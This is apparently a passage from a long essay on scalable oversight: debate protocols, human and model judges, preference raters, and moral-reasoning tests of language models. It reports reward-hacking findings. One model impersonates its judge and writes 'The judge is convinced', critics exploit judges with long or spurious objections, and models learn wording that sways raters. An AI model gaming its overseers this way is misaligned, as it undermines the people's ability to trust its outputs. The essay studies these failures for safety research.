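The students in the sorting study had trouble ordering arguments above their own stage, and nobody helped them. In a debate, each side has a reason to show the judge what is wrong with the other side's argument. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The judge only has to see which side's case holds up under criticism, rather than find the answer.

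### Checking without solving

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Few people could say offhand whether 8,051 is a prime number, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that it equals 83 × 97. Similarly, a reader who could never have found a proof can still check it line by line.

This stops working when the proof is too long to read. Suppose a chess player claims that a certain move wins. To check the claim, a judge would have to consider every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on. In a debate, the opponent names only the reply that seems most likely to refute the move. The first player answers it, and they continue until they reach a position simple enough for the judge to assess. If both sides play as well as possible, the judge can decide whether the claim is true from that single line of play.

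Irving and his co-authors made this comparison precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much work they take. A judge with limited time can check answers to problems in the class NP, where every correct "yes" has a short proof. With help from two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle problems in the class PSPACE, which also includes working out who wins many board games.

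The result assumes that the judge gets the last step right. If the judge prefers whichever final statement sounds loftier, the dishonest debater can still win at that step. Debate therefore still relies on recognition, but the judge has less to recognize and can decide by something close to elimination.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Sometimes the honest debater can't find the flaw in the other side's argument. Suppose a dishonest debater gives a hundred-step argument for a false conclusion, and one step is wrong. The honest debater has good independent evidence that the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step, so they can only tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge can't tell the two situations apart. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest debater doesn't need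 to know where the flaw is, as long as the argument is complex enough that the honest debater can't find it.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a response in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks one estimate and argues that it is too high or too low. They repeat this on that smaller claim until they reach one the judge can check.

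The estimator can doubt the conclusion without locating the flaw, because if each of the hundred steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance. To win, the prover has to identify a wrong estimate, which is hard without knowing where the flaw is.

The guarantee depends on a stability assumption, roughly that small errors in the estimates don't change the answer. The hundred-step argument violates it. If each step had a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument would have about a 90% chance, but at 99% per step it would have only about a 37% chance, and it is very hard to tell 99% from 99.9%. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on such fine distinctions, and some true claims may not have one. None of the experiments described below used this protocol.

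### People judging two AI debaters

In many experiments before 2025, the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. As Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate could beat consultancy under these conditions, but its advantage weakened when the judge could read the story too. The judges had probably benefited partly from learning what the story said through quotations, which is different from recognizing a better argument.

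Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave the debaters no secret text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Non-experts chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

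One pair of statements was about supersonic flight. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the country supported research into such flights but then concluded they weren't viable. The first debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the second replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who remembers Concorde can settle this without weighing the arguments.

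The study collected 507 human judgments in five experiments, but its main result comes from the 92 people who each judged one debate alone. Another 80 questioned a single consultant. A third group of 89 read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic.

| What people did | Judges | Correct before | Correct after | Average confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
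| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 and 73 |
| Read a debate, same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 and 68 |
| Read a debate, related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 and 57 |

Only the improvement in the second row was statistically significant. In that group, 19 people switched to the true statement and 4 switched away from it. If people had been guessing again, we would expect about two switches away from the truth for every three towards it, because 38 of them had started out right and 54 wrong. The debates evidently moved people in the right direction. But the group began below chance and ended with 53 correct answers out of 92, which is not clearly better than tossing a coin, so the evidence that they became good judges is weaker than the evidence that they improved.

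Consultancy made people much more confident but no more accurate. Consultants argued for both true and false statements, so a judge who believed every consultant would have been right about half the time.

Both debaters were the same model with the same word limit, so a general preference for polished prose would not have favoured the truth. This rules out a crude version of the surface account. A subtler cue might still have helped the judges, because the honest debater can cite real events and dates, while its opponent has to invent them or stay vague.

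Carro and colleagues did not measure comprehension. They asked each judge about an uncontroversial detail to check that the judge had paid attention, but did not ask anyone to restate an argument or explain a choice. The rise in accuracy could therefore have very different causes. If 15% of the judges had understood the decisive point and the rest had guessed, about 57.5% would have been right. The result would be the same if nobody had understood anything but everyone had chosen the side with more dates, and that side was right 57.5% of the time. If a debater learned to invent plausible dates, the judges who understood the decisive point would still do well, but those who relied on the number of dates would not.

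The related question comes a little closer to testing comprehension. After the debate about flight policy, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Someone who remembered only which debater had sounded better couldn't answer. But a judge could answer just by knowing that supersonic passenger planes had existed, without following the argument about the ban. Accuracy was 58.4%, which was not significantly above chance.

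Judges' confidence after a debate was somewhat informative about their accuracy. Among people who judged a debate alone or before a group discussion, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. When the researchers sorted judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes, the majority was right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Another set of judges discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after), but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

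### Model judges and panels

Debate had mixed effects on model judges. They already knew most of the answers, which left less room for improvement. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this drop was not quite significant. Three other commercial models showed no significant change.

The small open models did worse. The accuracy of Google's Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and it tended to favour whichever argument it read first. Carro and colleagues showed every debate in both orders, and Gemma was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, but only 27% of the time when it came second. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had a similar gap, at 83% and 42%. The order of two arguments has nothing to do with their merit, so this is a clear case of judging by a surface feature.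 Gemma's overall accuracy alone would have looked like guessing.

To study models that start out wrong, the researchers wrote a true or false general belief into the judge's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to move further towards whichever belief it was given. After debate, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. With the false belief, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. The researchers also instructed the judges to change their minds if they met good enough reasons, so these results may partly reflect how each model balances conflicting instructions.

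The researchers also used panels of three or seven judges, who read the debate separately and then discussed it. Judges in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, and in panels made up entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, correct minority judges switched more often than incorrect ones.

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Incorrect minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
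| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The first two rows are weak evidence, because the difference between correct and incorrect judges in the identical panels was not statistically significant and reversed in panels that mixed different models and personas. The evidence of pressure to conform is much clearer. In the three-judge identical panels without a required consensus, 25% of minority judges switched, compared with 8% of majority judges. Discussion significantly improved accuracy only in the seven-judge varied panels, from 58% to 64%. The researchers didn't test whether any of the models could restate the arguments that changed their answers.

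### Higher-quality arguments that persuade less

A judge may rate an argument as better without being persuaded by it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, an earlier paper by the same group (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), measured quality and persuasion separately. The researchers asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and other contested questions, and kept 145 questions on which each model's answers were stable. The models then debated both sides.

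When GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same model, it tended to find those against the model's own view clearer, more relevant and better supported. But Claude 3.5 Haiku, which judged the full debates, sided more often with debaters who were defending their own view.

This resembles the neuroscience experiments, where readers' satisfaction rose much more than their agreement. A model that defends a position it rejects may have to work harder and cite more examples, and a rater could reward the effort. The comparison is loose, however, because one model rated single arguments and a different model judged whole debates.

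The judge may also have simply agreed with the conclusions it favored. Some of the questions had fairly obvious answers, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have, and the debater and the judge probably held the same view on many of them. In debates where both sides spoke simultaneously, the judge picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues couldn't measure accuracy because the questions had no official right answers, and they did not use human judges or test comprehension.

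### Judges that check for themselves

Of these experiments, the one by Elasky and colleagues comes closest to measuring comprehension. They examined whether judges checked the answers or just trusted what they were told. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model, acting as a critic, could agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer in both conditions.

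The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct answers and incorrect ones. A judge that approved everything would get a poor score even if most answers were correct. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a reviewed sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Judge's own solving rate | Gain from debate over consultancy | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
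|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | 1.4 points, not significant | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 points, not significant | 67% | 53% |

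The second row is good evidence that a judge can recognize correct answers that it couldn't produce. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only about one puzzle in eight, yet a critic made it considerably better at judging solutions. These puzzles suit recognition well because the solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids, but if a critic says that a proposed rule fails on the second example, the judge can check that example directly.

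In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge usually checked the answer. In the other two, the critic was little or no better than the judge, and the judge checked less often when a critic was present. With only five pairings, we can't tell how much each factor matters.

The gpt-oss result shows that a judge's accuracy reveals little about how it decides. The judge checked independently in 82% of reviewed verdicts without a critic and 31% with one, but its accuracy barely changed. It had apparently relied on the critic's testimony instead of doing its own work, and the critic was about as reliable as the judge, so a misleading critic could have made it much less accurate.

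Even the successful judges may have partly deferred to the critic. Their scores came within three points of the critic's, which we would also expect if they had copied its verdicts. The high rates of checking are evidence against this, but the table covers only correct verdicts, and a judge can write out a derivation and still follow the critic.

Checking also doesn't guarantee understanding. The original instructions told the Qwen judges to be sceptical and work through an example. The 35B judge sometimes rejected a correct solution that both debaters supported, after making up a counterexample that often contained arithmetic mistakes. Simpler instructions improved the same judge's performance in consultancy and reduced the gain from debate to 7.3 points. A stronger judge with the original instructions reduced the gain to 3.3 points, because it needed less help.

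Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. In theory, debate relies on repeated exchanges to narrow a large dispute to a point small enough for the judge to assess, but in these tasks one specific objection was usually small enough already.

### Training debaters against a judge

None of the experiments so far trained the debaters on their judges' verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model this way to see whether it would learn to solve problems or to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). This is a severe test of the judge's ability to recognise merit, because training will teach the model to use any cue that sways the judge, even an irrelevant one.

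A model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether the final answers were correct. The judge stayed the same throughout, and could solve about 67% of the held-out problems alone. In the baseline condition, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate condition, the model that wrote the solutions also played a critic, and the two roles competed for the judge's votes. If six of eight votes accepted a solution, its author received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

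Without a critic, rewards kept rising while the solutions got worse. The model used authoritative language, claimed that problems were flawed and inserted comments written as if by the judge or the critic. This impersonation appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model wrote lines such as "The judge is convinced" in a version with a weaker judge.

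With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer, and the solutions didn't deteriorate in the same way. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap, but that is only two percentage points. It matters more that accuracy held up, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

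In preliminary runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, and their length led the judge to accept them on almost every problem. The researchers fixed this with limits of 50 to 150 words, but these left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect that debate training will usually end in judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They also describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions improved but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

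An extra round helped when the judge was very weak. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve problems by itself. Its verdicts were then most reliable when the author could answer the critic, and least reliable when there was no critic. The critic invented quotations, and the author replied with capital letters and accusations. It is rather surprising that such poor arguments helped, and Kenton and colleagues don't fully understand why.

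The researchers read samples of the judge's reasoning but did not measure how much it understood. A further experiment is relevant, though, in which they used the correct answers to train a critic in two ways. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, it learned to do so accurately. When they rewarded it for convincing the weaker judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been slow to change its verdicts, or its votes may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from.

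## Evidence from people and models that rate AI answers

Most preference raters see two answers to the same question and pick the one they like better. Nobody points out flaws to them, as an opponent would in a debate.

### How choices become a training signal

The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. It gives every answer a score and assumes that

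chance of choosing A over B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

How often raters choose A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, raters choose A half the time. If A is 1 point ahead, they choose it 73% of the time, and if it is 2 points ahead, 88%.

Developers adjust a reward model until its scores fit the raters' choices as closely as possible, whatever the reasons for those choices.

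Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a rater scores answers like this:

score = 1 × soundness + 0.3 × surface sophistication

Soundness is how good the reasoning is, and surface sophistication includes things like abstract vocabulary and a confident tone. One rater can tell every level of soundness apart, while another uses the same weights but can't tell levels above 4 from level 4, so it treats them all as 4. The students in the sorting study had a similar problem with the higher moral stages.

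| Answer | Soundness | Surface sophistication | Score from a rater who sees every level | Score from a rater who sees only up to level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| E | 4 | 6 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The rater who sees every level ranks C first, while the limited rater ranks E first and C fourth. The limited rater ranks the four answers at level 4 or above exactly in order of surface sophistication, even though the formula gives surface sophistication less than a third as much weight as soundness.

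When C and E are compared directly, the rater who sees every level chooses C 62% of the time, and the limited rater chooses it only 18% of the time. Adding more raters with the same limit doesn't help, because about 820 out of a thousand would choose E, and the reward model would learn to score E clearly higher.

The limited rater chooses by style because it can't compare the answers' soundness, not because it cares more about style than the other rater does. Even a weak preference for impressive wording, like the one in the neuroscience experiments, could therefore determine many of its choices.

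The damage seems small at first, because the limited rater still puts A last and E is a decent answer. But once a model's answers reach level 4, better reasoning adds nothing to their score, while each extra point of surface sophistication adds 0.3. Eventually the model can raise its score by giving up soundness that the rater can see in exchange for more surface sophistication. An answer with soundness 3 and surface sophistication 10 would get 6.0 from the limited rater, more than any of the five answers.

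Training tends to weaken the link between how sophisticated an answer sounds and how well reasoned it is, because it rewards any answer that sounds sophisticated. If the best-reasoned answers also sounded the most sophisticated, it wouldn't matter much that raters judge by sound, because they would still choose the right answers.

### Language models on moral-stage tests

Raters are in the limited rater's position on moral questions if most of the answers they read are above their own moral stage. Models' scores on moral-stage tests suggest that this is common.

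MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that GPT-4 had P scores comparable to those of graduate students. More recently, Han and Chua (2026) gave the revised DIT ten times to each of four chatbots current in August 2025 (*Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*). The first three columns of scores show the percentage of ranking points given to each group of items.

| Chatbot | Stages 2 and 3 | Stage 4 | Stages 5 and 6 (P score) | N2 |
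|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 20.6 | 16.4 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| Claude 4.1 | 22.4 | 20.0 | 57.6 | 58.7 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 18.8 | 21.8 | 59.4 | 57.9 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 14.8 | 21.4 | 63.8 | 64.3 |

All four chatbots scored a little higher than graduate and professional students, who averaged 54 on the original test. Claude 4.1 scored lower than Claude 4, even though it is the newer model.

The three percentages in every row add up to 100, which leaves nothing for the meaningless items. The chatbots apparently never ranked one of these items among the top four, unless Han and Chua left them out of the calculation. Avoiding such clumsy items is not very impressive, but it rules out a model that simply picks the loftiest sentence.

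The models may have scored high partly because they were familiar with the test. The revised version dates from 1999, and researchers have written a great deal about which items count as postconventional, so the models probably saw some of that writing in training. The DIT also measures only preference, and preference raters mostly read text that models produce.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested which stage of moral argument models produce. They gave 13 models six dilemmas, including Heinz's, and had other models assign a stage to more than 600 answers. About 55% of the answers were at stage 5, 31% at stage 6 and 10% at stage 4. The researchers roughly estimate that half of typical adult reasoning is at stage 4 and a fifth is at stages 5 and 6. Kohlberg's later scoring would make the share at stages 5 and 6 even smaller. Even the smallest model, Ministral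 8B, averaged 5.17.

No human scorer checked these stages. The three scoring models gave similar averages, between 5.35 and 5.47, but models with similar training could easily make the same mistake. Kohlberg warned scorers not to place anyone at stage 5 on vocabulary alone, and there are signs that the scoring models relied on wording in a similar way. Across the 13 models, the average stage correlated at .61 with how densely meaning was packed into the text and at .55 with sentence complexity. These and similar features together explained 68% of the differences in average stage, while model size alone explained 27%. Scoring based on wording would produce this pattern, but better reasoning may also require denser prose.

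It is fairly certain that models talk like people at stages 5 and 6, but less certain that their arguments have the structure of those stages. The language alone is enough to create the problem for raters. Someone at stage 3 or 4 who compares two chatbots' answers about the Heinz dilemma will usually be choosing between arguments that both sound postconventional, and the students in the sorting study agreed least about how to order such arguments.

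### Lofty reasons and the choices that go with them

Kasat and colleagues suspect that training has mostly taught models to imitate the language of mature moral reasoning without teaching them the reasoning itself. They call this hypothesis moral ventriloquism. Their main evidence is that some models, such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that fitted stage 3 or 4 better.

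A mismatch between a model's reasons and its choices is hard to interpret, because choices don't have stages in Kohlberg's scheme. A model that gives a stage 5 argument for obeying the law may be contradicting itself, or may just have reached a conclusion that the researchers associate with stage 4. In most models, reasons and choices were fairly closely associated (.61 overall, on a scale from 0 to 1).

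Kasat and colleagues also treat the models' consistency across dilemmas as a sign of empty rhetoric. The average stage ranged only from 5.28 for stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. But if nearly every answer gets a 5 or a 6, the averages can't vary much, and a person who really had reached stage 5 might be just as consistent.

They attribute the lofty language to training with human preferences. As evidence, they cite Qwen3-30B Coder, a coding model that had less of this training and supposedly scored lower. But its average stage was 5.33, higher than six of the other twelve models and equal to DeepSeek R1. It did use a sparser moral vocabulary.

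The evidence of inconsistency is better for what models decide. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes tests of nine leading models acting as agents in simulated dilemmas. Changing only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, could shift the rate of violations by up to 48 percentage points. A person would not seem to be acting on a principle if something morally irrelevant could change how often they broke a rule from one case in ten to six in ten.

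Models can also be too consistent. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), researchers reworded a set of moral scenarios and asked for new ratings. People's ratings of the two versions correlated at only .54, so the new wording evidently changed how they understood the scenarios, while GPT-4's ratings correlated at .99. GPT-4 is an old model, but the result is a warning. A model that gives the same verdict on two cases may be applying a principle, or it may have missed the difference between them.

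High-stage wording is a poor guide to whether a model's moral choices will be consistent. Nearly all the models use it, but their choices still vary with irrelevant settings.

### People rating AI moral advice

In 2024 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues showed American adults ten pairs of moral evaluations, each with one written by GPT-4 and one by a university student. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments* reports that the 299 participants, who didn't know the source, rated GPT-4's evaluations as better on almost every dimension, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness.

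Besides measuring approval, Aharoni and his colleagues told participants that a computer had written some of the evaluations and asked them to identify which. Participants did significantly better than chance, so they had noticed some difference between the two sets of texts. It could have been a difference in reasoning, but a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that style produced the higher ratings. Student answers are also easy to improve on, and a rater can correctly prefer GPT-4's answer to a hurried undergraduate's without being able to judge moral arguments at a high level.

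*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

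The nuance result suggests that raters weren't just giving the model high marks for everything. But all of the ratings, even the one for accuracy, are opinions, since a newspaper column's dilemmas have no answer key. If raters can't follow the best moral arguments, they might prefer GPT-4o because its explanations are clearer, it sounds more confident, or its advice is better. Asking raters to restate the advice they preferred would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

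In studies by Krügel and colleagues, cited by Han and Chua, people also followed ChatGPT's moral advice even when the reasoning behind it was weak, apparently because they were undecided and the advice gave them an easy way to decide. This is closer to the surface account than to the recognition account, though undecided people may follow advice from almost anyone.

Many evaluations of models have the same limitation. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on language models' ethical competence and criticized the field for focusing mainly on whether models match human judgments of carefully chosen scenarios. Matching people is a reasonable goal for simple cases, but for arguments that most people can't put in order, it would only teach a model to reproduce their confusion.

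### Order effects in raters

A simple way to check a rater is to swap the order of the two answers and ask again, as Carro and colleagues did with debates. A reliable rater should choose the same answer both times.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran this check on 650 questions with six answers each. In a preliminary sample, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44% and Llama 3 8B on 76%. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judges in the main study, failed to keep a consistent preference in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. People did worse than these two models, giving inconsistent verdicts on about a third of pairs in complex tasks.

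Judges were inconsistent roughly three times as often on a hard set of answers as on an easy set. The six answers in the easy set came from models of very different ability, while those in the hard set all came from the same capable model. This fits the Bradley–Terry illustration, in which irrelevant features decide the outcome once a rater can't see a difference in soundness. This is awkward for training, because a developer who wants to improve a model typically asks a judge to choose between several answers from that model.

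Feng and colleagues note that human raters can also miss subtle errors in long answers and tend to favor answers that match their own false beliefs. Annotators agreed with one another only 66% of the time in AlpacaFarm and 63% in MT-Bench, two well-known datasets. Some of this disagreement is about taste, but where a question has a right answer, many of these raters must have chosen the wrong one.

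Some remedies help a little. Having a judge write down its own criteria before comparing answers reduced the inconsistency by 16%, and using panels of models improved performance by up to 15%.

More consistent judges also seem to be more accurate. Each question in the LLMBar benchmark has one correct answer and one that has only surface appeal. Across 13 models, the judges that were most consistent when the answers were reordered also tended to be best at resisting the appealing wrong answers, with a rank correlation of .80. Consistency is therefore a promising sign of a good judge, at least among models not trained to be consistent.

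### Training a model to argue well

In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that training a language model on human approval could make its answers more convincing to people without making them more correct. The human raters in that study correspond to the limited raters in the illustration.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried something similar with moral arguments at Google DeepMind, using a model as the rater. They hoped that a model rewarded for arguing well would also learn to judge well.

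They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables* and used a logic program to confirm that nobody could fulfill both of the conflicting duties. A small model, Gemma 4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from an assigned ethical framework, such as utilitarianism. The same model then compared all 28 pairs of arguments in both orders and chose the better ones. The researchers turned these choices into rewards with a variant of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows ties:

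chance of preferring A to B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + ν × e^(score of B))

Here ν is a number greater than 1, and a larger ν makes ties more likely. With ν = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula.

Before training, they checked the judge against crowd ratings of 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments. Where the crowd strongly preferred one argument, the judge agreed 93% of the time, counting only pairs on which it gave the same verdict whichever argument came first. Where the crowd was nearly split, it agreed 55% of the time. A judge several times larger did only slightly better, at 95% and 57%. No judge could do very well on the close pairs, since the crowd's preference there may be little more than noise. But these comparisons matter most when all the arguments come from one model.

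The judge gave higher rewards to longer answers. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others in its group gained 0.30 standard deviations of reward, until the researchers subtracted a length penalty that removed the advantage. Answers still grew from 780 to 1,078 words, because the penalty compared each answer only with others written at the same time, and all of them were getting longer.

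With length controlled, the judge favored words like "must" and "should" more than any other feature the researchers tracked. The model responded by using many more of them, while "because", "though" and "even if" became rarer. It gave firmer verdicts with fewer reasons and concessions. But it also used "may" and "might" more often, so it hadn't simply become dogmatic.

The researchers then tested the model's moral judgment on material it had not trained on.

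| What they measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous case changed when they reordered the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice was indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with the narrator, whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picked the right moral for a fable, out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

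The model's verdicts became firmer and more consistent, but it sided with the person telling the story as readily as before and got slightly worse at understanding fables. A person reading its advice would probably have found it more impressive, and it would have scored better on a consistency check. Among the judges that Feng and colleagues tested, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, but consistency is not much evidence that a model's verdicts are right once training has pushed it towards firm ones.

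The judge may have been rewarding substance rather than style. When the researchers asked it about separate aspects of the model's arguments, its overall preference correlated much more strongly with its judgment of how well each argument dealt with opposing views (.94) than with its judgment of the rhetoric (.53). But a judge that mistakes firm wording for a good reply to an objection would produce the same pattern.

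The experiment used one small model that judged its own work, and no person evaluated the arguments. Two variants of the training gave a similar overall result, which makes a fluke less likely. Larger models may behave differently, although Kenton and colleagues found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) that a model trained without a critic also learned to impress its judge.

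### Judging research proposals

If raters struggle because the answers are too hard for them, stronger models should be better raters. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this on choosing between proposals for AI safety research, a task where nobody can look up the answer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least 2 points higher than the other. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time.

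The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Almost all the others scored within the margin of error of guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. But there is no sign that models with greater general ability are better at this kind of judgment.

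All the proposals came from the same model and had much the same format, so they probably differed little in polish. This makes the test a fairly good measure of whether a judge can detect differences in substance, and most models apparently didn't detect the ones the researchers saw.

Some of the failures came from irrelevant cues. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although the instructions told them not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Hiding the question improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

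Thinking longer helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. The other models in the same test did not reliably improve.

When the experts first scored proposals alone, they agreed with other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The 77% figure comes from pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because one expert saw a clear difference. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about what would work, which more careful reading wouldn't resolve.

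The test also measures only agreement with experts' preferences. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones produced useful results, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might occasionally have been right. One reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that the researchers and Fable 5 both had too little basis for their judgments, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web.

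Models do much better when they can run the experiments. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems, and a separate coding agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human experts, reaching the same results with less than half the computing power. People usually find it easier to recognize good work than to produce it. These two tests suggest the reverse for models, but Opus 5.5 could also see each experiment's result before designing the next one, while a model judging proposals never finds out whether it chose well.

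## Ways to check whether a judge has understood

When nobody can check a judge's verdict, people who rely on it need another way to tell whether the judge understood what it read. The studies of moral reasoning used or suggested five controls that test for understanding. An invented case shows how each would work.

Researchers toss a coin for each of 400 patients, and 200 of them get a new drug. Of these, 100 finish the course and 90 recover. The other 100 stop early, and 50 of them recover. Among the 200 untreated patients, 140 recover. Two debaters argue about whether the trial shows that prescribing the drug helps. One gives a plain, sound argument:

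> No. Count everyone who got the drug, including those who stopped taking it. 140 out of 200 recovered, the same as without it.

The other gives an elaborate, unsound one:

> Yes. Any rigorous assessment of therapeutic efficacy must isolate the population in which exposure was complete. Within that population recovery reached 90%, against 70% among controls, a differential that chance cannot plausibly explain.

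The second argument fails because patients who are already getting better may be more likely to finish the course.

### Restating the decisive argument

The first control is to make the judge name the point that decided its verdict before the verdict counts. "The second one ignored the people who dropped out, and they did worse" would pass, but "The first one was clearer" would not. This comprehension test adapts the paraphrase test from the interview experiments. A pass makes the surface account unlikely for that verdict, unless the judge copied a debater's words. A fail could mean that the judge went by how the arguments sounded, or that it recognized the better argument but couldn't say why it was better.

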